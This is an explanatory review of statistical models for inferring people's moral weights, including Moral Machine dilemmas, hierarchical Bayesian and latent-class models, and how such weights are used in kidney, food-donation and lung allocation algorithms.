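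The skip option also made people more confident in the answers they gave to dilemmas with a conflict. This suggests that forced choices, such as those in the Moral Machine, include answers from people who would rather not have answered. But how often people skip depends on the instructions. When Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer told participants that at most 10 per cent of responses to such cases are skips, participants skipped about 2 per cent of the dilemmas with a conflict. When they said at least 25 per cent, participants skipped 13 per cent.

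Another of their experiments compared fitted parameters with the views people endorse. The 787 participants read arguments between fictional respondents and decided whose work deserved approval. About 54 per cent sided with the deontologist throughout and 22 per cent with the utilitarian. Only 10 per cent held that killing is acceptable as a side effect of saving others but not as the means of doing so. Yet in every group, C and N differed between cases where the death was a side effect and cases where it was the means. The distinction seems to influence many people who do not endorse it. However, the side-effect cases also described the death as "highly likely" instead of certain, which may explain part of the difference.

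### Trading civilians against soldiers

Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, gave 1,745 American adults a dilemma that, unlike those above, allows a middle course. Country A is certain to defeat country B. If A fights conventionally, 6 million soldiers will die. If it kills 4 million civilians by bombing, B will surrender at once and almost no soldiers will die. A can also combine the two by bombing fewer civilians, which saves about six soldiers for every four civilians killed. Each participant answered 21 versions with different numbers, first under one description of the people involved and then under another. In the baseline description, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts.

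Guzmán and colleagues fitted the average answers with a "rightness function" of the number of civilians spared, c, and soldiers saved, s:

v = α^(1/σ) c^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) s^((σ−1)/σ)

Here α is the weight on civilians, and σ measures how strongly answers respond to the number of soldiers saved per civilian killed. The estimate of σ was about 2, which makes the function close to √(αc) + √((1 − α)s). In the baseline, α was 0.61. With lives counted in millions, sparing all 4 million civilians scores 1.56 and saving all 6 million soldiers scores 1.53, but sparing 2 million civilians and saving 3 million soldiers scores 2.19. The compromise scores higher because, with square roots, each additional life of one kind adds less than the one before. With a plain weighted sum, one of the extremes would score highest, apart from ties.

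The weight on civilians rose to 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered and fell to 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war. These shifts make moral sense, but they mean that α measures the weight on civilians in a described situation, not in general.

The main test was whether each person's answers satisfied the generalized axiom of revealed preference, which economists use to check whether choices could come from maximizing a single function. Suppose someone spares 1 million civilians and saves 3 million soldiers when they could have saved 6 million soldiers and no civilians. In another version of the dilemma, they save 5 million soldiers and no civilians when they could have spared 1 million civilians and saved 4 million soldiers. The first choice implies that saving 1 million civilians and 3 million soldiers is better than saving 5 million soldiers alone. The second implies the reverse,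 so no function that counts more lives as better can produce both choices.

In the baseline, 71 per cent of participants had no violations, compared with 77 per cent when the civilians were described as willing and 78 per cent when the soldiers were. Simulated participants who answered at random had a median of 61 violations. The percentages for real participants are somewhat inflated, because anyone who gives the same extreme answer 21 times automatically has no violations. Participants who chose compromises provide a better test, and between 58 and 64 per cent of them had no violations.

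Guzmán and colleagues took this as evidence against Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, in which an emotional reaction that rules out harm conflicts with slower reasoning that adds up lives. Greene answered that his theory allows compromises. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) responded that the theory still can't produce compromises that obey the axioms of rational choice.

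Guzmán and colleagues go further and argue that no inflexible rule could do so either. This seems too strong. Always choosing the halfway point would pass, apart from rounding, because it is the same as maximizing the product of c and s. That rule can't explain the average answers, since participants wanted to save a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them. But it shows that we can't tell from consistent answers alone how a person arrived at them.

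### Adding response times

Crockett and colleagues also found that deciders hesitated longer when the shocks were for somebody else, and that the most altruistic took the longest. Crockett suggested that they may have been making moral calculations. Drift-diffusion models offer another explanation for slow answers. In these models, a person accumulates noisy evidence for one option over the other until the total reaches a threshold. The average speed of accumulation, called the drift, is a weighted sum of the features. The response time is the time to reach the threshold plus a constant for reading and pressing the button.

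If the evidence starts midway between two thresholds, each at a distance a, and the drift is d, the probability of choosing the favoured option is 1/(1 + e^(−2ad)), with the noise set to a standard amount. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with 2ad as the score difference. We can use response times to distinguish somebody with strong preferences who decides hastily from somebody with weak preferences who decides carefully, which we can't do from choices alone. Doubling a and halving d leaves the choice probabilities unchanged but makes the average decision take four times as long, not counting the constant.

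*A Neurocomputational Model of Altruistic Choice and Its Implications* (2015) applied such a model to decisions about money for oneself and another person. In the model, choices take longer when the options are close in value. This explains why generous choices are sometimes slower and sometimes faster than selfish ones, without assuming that instinct competes with deliberation. The model also implies that some generous acts are mistakes, made when noise in the decision process leads people to choose the generous option even though they value their own payoff more. *Hierarchical Drift-Diffusion Model for Moral Dilemma*, by Kim, Pescetelli and colleagues, fitted a model of this type to 6,500 Moral Machine decisions.

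### Considerations without a parameter

In all these designs, the experimenter decides in advance which considerations get a parameter. If something else influences people's choices, its effect appears in the estimates of those parameters or as noise. A participant who is afraid to overrule a superior, as in Baron and Goodwin's objection, may appear to care little about norms or to prefer inaction.

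The shock experiment may have a similar problem. Deciders paid twice as much to spare a stranger as to spare themselves, but gave only 20 per cent of their winnings to charity at the end. Perhaps they mainly disliked profiting from pain they had caused, and did not value the stranger's welfare so highly. The model has no parameter for that dislike, so it would appear as a higher κ for others. In the war dilemma, somebody who believes that bombing civilians is forbidden, however many soldiers it would save, gets an α of 1, as does somebody who weighs the two groups and gives soldiers no weight.

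## Estimating individual and group weights together

In the shock experiment, researchers had about 150 answers from each person and only a few parameters to estimate. A Moral Machine session gives thirteen answers, and the model that Kim and colleagues use has eighteen weights, so many different sets of weights fit one person's answers equally well. Logistic regression can also fail to produce a finite estimate. If a visitor saves the larger group every time, a weight of 5 per life makes her answers more probable than a weight of 1 does, and a weight of 50 makes them more probable still, so the likelihood never reaches a maximum.

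Researchers can avoid the problem by fitting one set of weights to many people. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) does this for the Moral Machine, pooling all the responses from each country and leaving out countries with fewer than 1,000. Pooled weights are precise, but people's opposing preferences cancel out, as they do in average marginal effects.

Another option is to study only people who judged many dilemmas. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) keeps Moral Machine respondents with between 100 and 500 responses. These respondents are probably an unusual minority, since 100 responses take about eight sessions. In the data behind *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), 1,303,778 people made 18,254,285 comparisons, an average of 14 each.

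A hierarchical Bayesian model can use everyone's answers, including those of people who stopped after thirteen dilemmas, because it draws on the distribution of weights in the group when a person's own answers leave their weights uncertain.

### Partial pooling

A case study for users of Stan, a program for fitting Bayesian models, compares the methods by how much they assume weights vary across the population. Estimating each person's weights separately amounts to assuming infinite variance, while pooling everyone amounts to assuming zero variance. Partial pooling assumes something in between and estimates the variance from the data.

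Suppose that one visitor's answers, taken alone, give a weight of 2.0 for some feature, with a standard error of 1.0. In her group, the weights for this feature have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Each piece of information counts in proportion to its precision, which is one divided by its variance. Her own estimate has a precision of 1/1.0² = 1 and the group has a precision of 1/0.5² = 4, so the combined estimate, called the posterior mean, is

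(1 × 2.0 + 4 × 0.5) / (1 + 4) = 0.8

We can also say that her estimate keeps a fifth of its distance from the group mean: 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.8. In general, the share it keeps is the group variance divided by the sum of the group variance and the squared standard error. Giacomini, Lee and Sarpietro (2023), in *Individual Shrinkage for Random Effects*, give the same formula for repeated measurements of any kind. As a person answers more questions, the standard error falls and the share rises. If her own estimate stayed at 2.0, the result would change like this:

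| Answers | Standard error | Share kept | Posterior mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 52 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 208 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

How much weights vary within the group matters as much as the number of answers. If the group's standard deviation were 2.0, the visitor's posterior mean would be 1.7 after only thirteen answers, keeping four fifths of the distance between the group mean and the estimate from her answers alone. The model estimates this standard deviation from how much people's answers differ beyond what noise would produce, so the researcher doesn't set it by hand.

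### The model step by step

In the coding by Kim and colleagues, the list of survivors and circumstances, Θ, has 24 entries. The grid that translates it into broader features is a matrix, A, with 18 rows and 24 columns. The score of an outcome is then the weighted sum

u = w · AΘ

with the Bradley-Terry model as the choice rule.

The matrix reduces the number of weights and makes answers about one character informative about others. For example, a choice involving a female doctor affects the estimated weight on "doctor", which also affects predictions about male doctors. This requires assuming that a female doctor's value is the sum of the values of her features.

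The hierarchical part is an assumption about where individuals' weights come from. Person i's eighteen weights are a draw from a multivariate normal distribution, the version of the bell curve for several quantities at once:

wᵢ ~ Normal(w_g, Σ_g)

Here w_g is the list of average weights in the group, which Kim and colleagues call the group norm, though it isn't a rule that the group enforces. The diagonal of the covariance matrix Σ_g contains the variance of each weight, which shows how much people disagree about the importance of the corresponding feature. The other entries show which weights tend to vary together.

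These other entries let the model use evidence about one weight to estimate another. Kim and colleagues expect, for instance, that a culture that values infants highly will also value pregnant women highly. Suppose both weights have a group mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, with a correlation of 0.8. A visitor's answers about babies raise her estimated weight for infancy from 0.5 to 0.8, as in the example above, but none of her thirteen dilemmas includes a pregnant woman. Her estimated weight for pregnancy still rises, to 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.74. With no correlation, it would stay at 0.5.

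A Bayesian model also needs a prior, a distribution describing which values are plausible before anybody has answered. For the group norm, Kim and colleagues use a normal distribution centred on zero, so a preference for the young is initially as likely as a preference for the old. For the covariance matrix, they use the LKJ distribution, named after Lewandowski, Kurowicka and Joe, with its shape parameter η set to 2. When η is 1, every possible correlation matrix is equally likely, and larger values favour weaker correlations. The number of features has a stronger effect here than η does. With eighteen features, each correlation has a prior mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.22, so it would take a lot of evidence to infer a correlation of 0.8. The LKJ distribution covers only correlations, so a complete model also needs a prior for how widely each weight varies. Kim and colleagues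 do not mention one.

Bayes' rule combines these parts into the posterior, the distribution of all the unknown quantities given the choices:

P(w, w_g, Σ_g | choices) ∝ P(choices | w) × P(w | w_g, Σ_g) × P(w_g) × P(Σ_g)

The first factor on the right favours individual weights that explain the person's answers. The second penalizes weights that would be unusual in the group, which pulls the individual estimates towards the group mean. The last two are the priors.

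Kim and colleagues illustrated the model by fitting it to 1,287 choices by 99 respondents in Denmark. The model has 1,782 individual weights for these respondents, plus 18 means, 18 variances and 153 correlations for the group. Because there are more unknowns than choices, the estimates depend on the assumed distribution as well as on the data. The fitted weights differed among three respondents they picked as examples, but nobody knows these respondents' true weights, so the illustration can't show whether the estimates are right.

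### Tests against simpler models

Prediction provides a better test. Kim and colleagues took the first thirteen choices of 10,000 randomly selected respondents and drew samples of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 people. With eight choices per person for fitting and five for prediction, they compared the model's accuracy with that of three simpler models:

| Model | What has a weight | Whose weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
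| Benchmark 1 | each character and circumstance | one set for everybody |
| Benchmark 2 | each abstract feature | one set for everybody |
| Benchmark 3 | each abstract feature | a separate set for each person, with no group |
| Hierarchical model | each abstract feature | a set for each person, drawn from the group |

The gap in accuracy between benchmarks 1 and 2 isolates the gain from describing characters by their features. The hierarchical model's gap with benchmark 2 shows the gain from letting people differ, and its gap with benchmark 3 shows the gain from using the rest of the group's answers. In Kim and colleagues' graph, accuracy rose with sample size for the hierarchical model and benchmarks 1 and 2. It did not rise for benchmark 3, as one would expect, since that benchmark does not use other people's answers.

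This is good evidence that a person's eight answers are more useful when combined with other people's. It doesn't show how much the covariance contributes, because benchmark 3 lacks both the group mean and the correlations. Separating their effects would require a fifth model that has a group mean but treats the eighteen weights as unrelated. The test also provides little information about cultures, because Kim and colleagues treated each sample as one group even though its members came from around the world.

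They also checked the model against response times, which they had not used to fit it. For 1,727 respondents in the United States, they computed the predicted probability of swerving in each of 22,451 dilemmas and measured the certainty of the decision by how far that probability was from one half. They left out responses that took more than 120 seconds, since visitors could leave and come back. People answered faster when the predicted certainty was higher. This supports the idea that a small difference in scores makes a dilemma hard, as drift-diffusion models also predict. It supports the hierarchy less strongly, because a model with one set of weights for everybody could also identify many of the hard dilemmas.

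### Whose average, and what shape

A person's estimate depends on which group she is placed in. In the earlier example, the visitor's own estimate of 2.0 became 0.8 because her group had a mean of 0.5. In a group with the same spread and a mean of 1.5, identical answers would have given her 1.6. Kim and colleagues allow the group to be a country, a culture or a region, and they infer a visitor's country from where she connects to the website. A tourist would therefore be grouped with residents of the country she is visiting. People of the same religion or profession in another country might be a better guide to her views, but the model can't take this into account if the researcher has grouped people by country. Giacomini and colleagues describe this as a question of relevance, since standard methods treat every other member of the group as equally informative about the person.

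The bell curve is a further assumption. *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* (2020) supports it with the central limit theorem, which implies that weights in a population will be roughly normal if each weight is the sum of many separate influences. This reasoning would fail for a weight that depends mainly on one thing, such as whether a person accepts a particular religious prohibition.

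Suppose that half the population has a weight of 0 for some feature and the other half a weight of 2. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1. If a visitor's own answers give 2.0 with a standard error of 1.0, a normal model estimates her weight at 1.5 and gives the highest probability to values near 1.5, although nobody has such a weight. A model that allowed for the two groups would give an 88 per cent chance that her weight is 2 and a 12 per cent chance that it is 0.

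Statisticians disagree about how much harm comes from assuming the wrong shape for the distribution across individuals. McCulloch and Neuhaus (2011), in *Misspecifying the Shape of a Random Effects Distribution*, argue that the harm is often slight. They analysed the blood pressure of 2,763 women over several years under four different assumptions about how the women varied, and the estimated effects of weight and medication hardly changed. Vu, Hui and colleagues (2024), in *Random Effects Misspecification and its Consequences for Prediction*, studied predictions for individuals in populations that were mixtures of several bell curves. Assuming a single bell curve almost always increased the prediction errors, especially when there were few observations per individual, but the intervals around the predictions remained about as reliable overall.

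These findings are compatible because average effects can be accurate even when individual estimates are not. But McCulloch and Neuhaus mostly consider models in which people differ only in their starting level, and they note that fewer results exist for models in which the effects also differ. In the Moral Machine model, every weight differs between people. If a population divides into camps, the group norm is probably more trustworthy than the weights estimated for any one person from thirteen answers.

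### Unusual people

Even with the right group and the right shape, partial pooling improves accuracy on average but not for everyone. In the original example, the group mean is 0.5, the group standard deviation is 0.5 and the standard error is 1.0. Pooling cuts the mean squared error across the whole group from 1.0 to 0.2. But someone whose true weight is 2.0 gets a pooled estimate of 0.8 on average, and their mean squared error rises from 1.0 to about 1.5. Roughly one person in seventy has a true weight more than about 2.4 group standard deviations from the group mean, and would get a better estimate from their own thirteen answers alone.

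Giacomini and colleagues call this effect the "tyranny of the majority". They propose setting the amount of pooling separately for each person, using only that person's history, so that people far from the mean are pulled toward it less. They apply the idea to employer discrimination and earnings forecasts. It may be hard to apply to the Moral Machine, where a person's history is just thirteen choices spread over many features.

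The errors are also systematic, because pooling makes people with rare views look more conventional than they are. In this example, the pooled estimates have a standard deviation of about 0.22 across people, while the true weights have a standard deviation of 0.5. A plot of the individual estimates would therefore make the group appear to agree far more than it does. The variances in Σ_g are a better measure of disagreement.

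Some applications don't require estimating each individual's weights. Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, reused answers from an earlier kidney study in which 289 people had compared eight imaginary patients in all 28 pairs. The patients differed in age, drinking and whether they had had skin cancer. Freedman fitted a normal distribution of weights on these three features. Whenever a new patient-donor pair entered a simulated exchange, the program drew new weights from the distribution to score the possible recipients of that donor's kidney. Some cases are therefore scored with weights that few people hold, which a pooled model would have averaged with everyone else's.

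Freedman's simulations drew rankings of the eight types of patient, and the program used the same draws to choose recipients. The recipients' average rank was 3.24, where 1 is best, compared with 3.66 with one set of scores for everybody and 4.06 with equal scores. But using the same draws to choose recipients and to rank them gave the program an advantage on this measure, so the result doesn't show that the people surveyed would have preferred its decisions.

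### Classes instead of a bell curve

A latent-class model replaces the continuous distribution with a small number of classes. Everyone in a class has the same weights, but the researcher doesn't know in advance who belongs to which. The probability of a choice is the sum, over the classes, of each class's share of people multiplied by the probability that a member would make that choice. Fitting the model estimates the shares and weights together, and Bayes' rule then gives each person's probability of belonging to each class. Each person's estimated weights are pulled towards those of the class they most resemble rather than towards one overall mean, but someone who resembles no class will still be fitted into one.

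Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021), in *Computer Says I Don't Know*, applied such a model to 99 Dutch car commuters who had each voted for or against sixteen transport schemes. A scheme could raise or lower four things: car tax by €300 a year, commuting time by 20 minutes a day, serious injuries by 100 a year and deaths by 5 a year. These are the weights in a model with three classes:

| | Financially driven (14%) | Want it all (65%) | Efficient (22%) |
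| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tax | −2.56 | −0.97 | −1.02 |
| Travel time | −0.12 | −0.33 | −1.72 |
| Serious injuries | −0.21 | −1.92 | −0.75 |
| Deaths | −0.56 | −1.41 | −0.36 |

These weights imply trade-offs between deaths and commuters' time that differ between classes, a difference that a single set of weights would hide. In the largest class, one fewer death per year is worth about 17 minutes of every car commuter's working day. In the "efficient" class it is worth less than one minute, though the weight on deaths in that class is uncertain.

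Martinho and colleagues then tested whether the classes affected decisions. They scored 5,000 random pairs of policies with a one-class model and with a rule that averaged the three classes' scores in proportion to their size. The two methods favored different policies in only 85 pairs. This is limited evidence that the classes don't matter, because an average of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so the three-class rule also reduces to one set of weights. Modeling how people's weights differ doesn't solve the problem of how to combine them.

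A larger Dutch study shows how an average can hide opposite attitudes. In *What Value Do Dutch Citizens Place on Health Interventions*, Meulman, Rotteveel and colleagues (2026) asked 614 adults to make twelve choices between health programmes. Across all respondents, a programme that mainly helped people on lower incomes had a weight of −0.32 compared with one that helped all incomes equally, which suggests a mild dislike. When the researchers divided respondents into four classes, one class (27 per cent) strongly opposed such programmes, with a weight of −1.69, and its members mostly cited equality as their reason. Another class (29 per cent) was neutral or slightly in favour, and its members often mentioned the vulnerable position of people on low incomes.

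The number of classes is partly the researcher's decision. Researchers usually compare models using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which combines fit with a penalty for extra parameters; lower values are better. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), which studies preferences about the ethical attributes of AI systems, the BIC was lower for four classes than for three or five. Martinho and colleagues found that it was still falling at four classes, but preferred three because they were easier to interpret. Meulman and colleagues found that it fell up to nine classes, the most they tried, and chose four for similar reasons. When every extra class lowers the BIC, people may differ by degree more than by type, in which case the class names describe regions of a continuous range.

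There is some evidence that people think of one another's motives in this way. In *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025), participants predicted how others would divide money. A Bayesian model with a continuous range of possible motives matched their predictions better than over 15,000 models with discrete types. However, the study tested how people represent others' motives, and those representations could be wrong.

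### Neural networks and newer models

A neural network can predict choices without any assumption about how weights are distributed. *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* compares such a network with the hierarchical model on simulated Moral Machine respondents, whose true weights the researchers set. They created one population with normally distributed weights, based roughly on the Danish estimates, and five with skewed weights but the same means and covariances. Each population had 3,000 people, 1,000 of whom were used only for testing. As in the original evaluation, they used eight answers per person for fitting and five for prediction.

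The researchers gave the Bayesian model the exact mean and covariance of each population, so its only error was the assumption that the weights were normally distributed. When the weights were skewed, the neural network still predicted better than the Bayesian model, even though it gave the same prediction for everybody who faced the same dilemma. Adjusting the network with a person's own eight answers made no significant difference. The Bayesian model always beat a model that estimated each person separately with no prior, even when its own prior had the wrong shape.

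This shows that the assumed shape can matter, but the comparison has limits. The Bayesian model had an advantage that no real study could give it, but the network learned from up to 2,000 people, whereas Kim and colleagues used at most 128. The simulated respondents all followed a linear utility model, so the test doesn't show how well either method would work for people who reason differently. The network also produces no weights, so a researcher who wants to know how people trade age against numbers would have to infer this from its predictions.

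In *AllotNet*, Nowak (2026) tries to combine a flexible model with readable weights. The model is meant for judgements about who should receive humanitarian aid first. It contains eight sets of weights on seven criteria, and a component called the gate blends them according to what is known about the participant. The researcher therefore doesn't have to decide beforehand which grouping matters, such as country. So far Nowak has trained the model only on 5.6 million simulated sessions with artificial participants. It recovered the participants' hidden moral types with a score of 0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

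Real data will be much scarcer. One part of AllotNet is a small neural network with 2,353 weights, and Nowak cites a rule of thumb that calls for at least 50 observations per weight, or about 118,000. The planned study should yield several thousand comparisons in each section of its sample. For data on that scale, Nowak has registered a hierarchical Bayesian mixed logit as the model to compare with AllotNet. A mixed logit is a choice model in which each person's weights are drawn from a chosen distribution, so the models of Kim and colleagues and of Freedman both belong to this family. *MixDPO* (2026), which applies the mixed logit to training language models on human preferences, treats the choice of that distribution as a central modelling decision.

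## Stakeholder weights in allocation algorithms

A fitted model predicts what people would choose, but the designers of an algorithm that allocates kidneys or food must also decide how it will use the weights. The simplest method is to add up each claimant's weighted features and offer the resource to the highest scorer. When an algorithm has to make many assignments at once, the weights can instead be coefficients in the objective it maximizes. They can also break ties between solutions that are equally good by some other measure.

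The same weights can give opposite results depending on whether an algorithm maximizes the total score or uses scores only to break ties. Suppose an exchange can arrange a transplant either for one patient with a score of 1.0 or for two others with scores of 0.3 and 0.2. If it maximizes the total score, it treats the one patient, since 1.0 is more than the others' combined 0.5. If it maximizes the number of transplants and uses scores only to break ties, it treats the two.

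Coefficients can also be assigned to the people a decision affects, rather than to features. In *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024) try to infer from a policymaker's past decisions how much weight the policymaker gave each person's benefit and how much extra concern the policymaker had for the worst off. If one policy gives two people benefits of 3 and 0 and another gives them 1 each, a policymaker who adds up benefits will prefer the first, and one who looks only at the worst-off person will prefer the second.

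### Breaking ties between kidney patients

Many people who need a kidney have a friend or relative who would give one but is medically incompatible. A kidney exchange looks for cycles of these patient-donor pairs in which each donor's kidney suits the patient in the next pair. Finding the best set of cycles is too hard by hand, so exchanges in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands use algorithms, often with priorities set by a committee. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, tested whether the priorities could come from the public instead.

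The researchers first asked which characteristics should count. A hundred people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, each listed four that a kidney allocation policy "morally ought" to take into account and four that it ought not. Age came up 80 times as something that ought to count and 10 times as something that ought not. Behaviour that affects health, such as diet and drug use, came up 53 and 5 times, respectively, and other health problems 44 and 9 times. Having dependents came fourth, with 18 and 5. The researchers kept only the first three. They had given age as an example in the instructions, which probably inflated its count.

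They then turned each characteristic into a choice of two values and asked 289 other people to compare the eight possible patients in all 28 pairs. These are the answers that Freedman later reused. Here, Freedman and colleagues pooled all 8,092 choices and fitted the Bradley-Terry model in its original form, which works with ratios of scores:

| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Other illness | Separate score | Score from three weights |
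| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | rare | none | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 30 | rare | skin cancer in remission | 0.236 | 0.291 |
| 30 | frequent | none | 0.103 | 0.132 |
| 70 | rare | none | 0.070 | 0.089 |
| 30 | frequent | skin cancer in remission | 0.036 | 0.038 |
| 70 | rare | skin cancer in remission | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| 70 | frequent | none | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| 70 | frequent | skin cancer in remission | 0.003 | 0.003 |

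The last column comes from a model with one weight per characteristic. Being 70 multiplies a patient's score by 0.089, frequent drinking by 0.132 and cancer by 0.291. The paper prints this column in a different order, apparently by mistake, because only the order above fits both an additive model and people's choices. The simulations used the separate scores.

The adapted algorithm first finds the largest number of patients who can receive a kidney, then chooses the solution with the highest total score among those that reach this number. Freedman and colleagues did not want the scores to affect the number of transplants, because nobody in the survey had chosen between, say, two patients of one type and three of another. They also point out that the top patient's score is four times the second's because people chose the top patient so consistently. This doesn't mean that saving the top patient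 is four times as important.

In 20 simulations of five years each, the adapted algorithm and the standard one both matched about 62 per cent of pairs overall. The standard algorithm matched every type of patient at about that rate, whereas the adapted one matched the top type nearly twice as often as the bottom type. Almost all the change was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB.

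When the researchers replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones, from 1 down to 0.993, the matches were almost the same. The scores serve only as a tie-breaker, so if two solutions differ only in which of two patients gets a kidney, the patient with the higher score gets it, however small the gap. The size of the gaps can matter when solutions differ by more than one patient. For example, the first and last patients in the table have a higher total than the second and third under the original scores (1.003 against 0.339), but a lower total under the evenly spaced scores (1.993 against 1.997). Such cases must have been rare in the simulations.

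A tie-breaker also turns a majority view into a fixed rule. The scores imply that about 19 per cent of people would choose the second patient over the first, but the algorithm would never make that choice if the rest of the solution were the same. Freedman criticized the method for this, which is partly why the later model draws its weights from a distribution.

Freedman and colleagues call their study a proof of concept and do not recommend using its weights in a real exchange. A real policy would need to distinguish more than two ages, and the people setting it would need expert advice on matters such as the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission. The researchers would also want patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff to take part. They say the right mix isn't obvious, since medical training doesn't help much in judging whether a patient's small children should count.

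### Matching food donations

For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh. Shops and caterers with surplus food call the non-profit, a dispatcher picks a food pantry, shelter or similar organization to receive the food, and a volunteer drives it there. On a busy day, each dispatcher had to place more than 100 donations. Overall, 20 per cent of the recipient organizations were getting 70 per cent of the donations.

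The researchers recruited 23 participants from four groups: the organization's staff, recipient organizations, volunteers and donors. From earlier interviews they chose eight features:

- the travel time between donor and recipient
- the number of clients the recipient serves
- access to fresh food in the clients' neighbourhood
- median income there
- the poverty rate there
- the time since the recipient's last donation
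- the number of donations it had received in three months
- whether the food was a common type, such as bread, or an uncommon one, such as meat

All 23 participants made 40 to 50 choices, each between two randomly generated recipients. The researchers used Thurstone's version of the choice rule to fit a separate set of weights to each person's choices. Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rule as a second model, assigning points to different values of each feature. Thirteen participants then made another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain their first model, in case writing the rule had changed their minds.

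The 15 participants with two models then chose which one would represent them. A researcher showed them both as graphs, without revealing which was which, and went through the cases where the models disagreed with each other or with the participant's answers to 50 new comparisons. Ten chose the model fitted to their comparisons. For the 14 people with complete data, the fitted models predicted an average of 83 per cent of the new answers and the self-written rules 78 per cent. Individual results varied widely. One volunteer's fitted model got only 56 per cent right, while her own rule got 80 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours the fitted models, because many participants had retrained theirs after writing the rule.

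Not everyone chose the more accurate model. The director of a shelter and food pantry chose his own rule, which predicted 76 per cent of his answers, over a fitted model that predicted 90 per cent. He thought a policy should come from principles, and he did not trust his case-by-case answers. If he was right, the fitted model's accuracy only showed how well it reproduced judgements he didn't endorse.

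The two methods also drew out different priorities from the same person. One staff member's rule favoured recipients in poor areas, but when she compared pairs she thought about day-to-day operations and gave more weight to travel time. She kept the model fitted to her comparisons because she considered it more realistic. A volunteer found that he had sometimes favoured large organizations and sometimes small ones, and decided while writing his rule that size should not count. For him, at least, writing a rule helped form the weight he gave to size.

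In the finished system, everyone's model ranks the possible recipients of each donation, and a weighted vote combines the rankings. Lee and colleagues ran it on 1,760 past donations. They measured inequality with the Gini index, where 0 means every recipient gets the same number of donations and 100 means one recipient gets them all. The index was 68 for the dispatchers' actual decisions and 42 for the algorithm. The half of recipients who got the least received about 5 per cent of donations from the dispatchers and about 20 per cent from the algorithm. With the algorithm, the median poverty rate in the recipients' areas rose from 18.3 to 21.6 per cent, and the median distance fell from 6.15 to 5.5 miles.

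The more equal distribution is weak evidence for the learned weights, because choosing recipients at random gave an even lower index of 32. Dispatchers tended to pick organizations they remembered giving to recently, and almost any system that considered the full list would spread donations more widely. The shift toward poorer areas is better evidence, since random choice would not favour them. The test used historical records, so it couldn't show whether recipients would accept the food or volunteers would agree to the trips. Lee and colleagues planned to put the system into use next.

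### Points for donor lungs

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) makes the rules for allocating donated organs in the United States. Its old rules for lungs gave priority to candidates within 250 nautical miles of the donor hospital, so a much sicker candidate at 251 miles could lose to one at 249. In *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (2021), Miller and Alcorn set out a replacement, a score out of 100 that combines all the criteria. Each criterion has a weight and a rating scale, which converts a candidate's circumstances into a number from 0 to 100. Urgency has a weight of 25 per cent, so a candidate with an urgency rating of 75.608 gets 18.902 points for it. The total is a weighted sum, as in a utility model, but there is no choice rule, because the candidate with the highest score always gets the first offer.

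To help set the weights, OPTN used the analytic hierarchy process, a method in which people compare criteria instead of patients. They say which of two criteria is more important and by how much, on a scale from 1 to 9. If someone considers urgency twice as important as being hard to match, and being hard to match three times as important as efficiency, the weights are 60, 30 and 10 per cent. When a person's answers conflict, the method finds a compromise. In 2020, 196 people completed the exercise, as did members of OPTN's Lung Transplantation Committee.

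Analysts also estimated the weights implicit in the old rules by fitting a score to the rankings those rules produced. The contrast was stark:

| | Efficiency, mainly distance (%) | Priority for children (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old rules, as estimated | 81 | 4 |
| Committee's answers | 9 | 26 |
| Community's answers | 10 | 22 |
| Weights adopted in December 2021 | 10 | 20 |
| Weights since May 2026 | 15 | 18.9 |

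Staff then showed the committee the trade-offs its answers implied. According to the OPTN minutes of 21 October 2020, having one day less to live without a transplant had counted as much under the old rules as being 1.2 nautical miles closer to the donor. It counted as much as 27 miles in the community's answers and 47 in the committee's. One member found the figures "unsettling" and said they would have answered differently if they had seen numbers during the exercise. Staff had considered asking people to choose between detailed cases, but thought this worked less well with patients. They assured members that the results did not bind the committee.

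The answers depended on the range people had in mind, as stated importance generally does. Committee members had been thinking of survival for one year after a transplant, which most recipients achieve, and said they would have given long-term survival more weight. The committee later switched to five-year survival, partly because of public comments.

The rating scales also affect how much a criterion counts. If d is the number of days a candidate can expect to live without a transplant over the next year, the urgency points in the original score were

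25 × (25^(1 − d/365) − 1) / 24

Having one day less adds about 0.21 points for a candidate with ten days left, but only 0.016 for a candidate with 300. The committee reasoned that when a day passes, someone with four days left loses a quarter of their remaining chance of an offer, while someone with 100 days left loses a hundredth. Nobody in the exercise was asked about the shape of this curve.

The committee started its simulations with two sets of weights close to the answers, one that favoured distance and one that favoured patients who are biologically hard to match. It then tried six combinations with efficiency at 10, 15 or 20 per cent. It chose 25 per cent each for urgency and survival after transplant, 15 for biological disadvantages, 20 for children, 5 for people who had donated an organ, and 10 for efficiency. The simulation predicted 260 deaths on the waiting list with these weights,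 compared with 435 under the old rules. Giving urgency twice the weight of later survival would have cut the figure to 231, but the community had weighted the two about equally.

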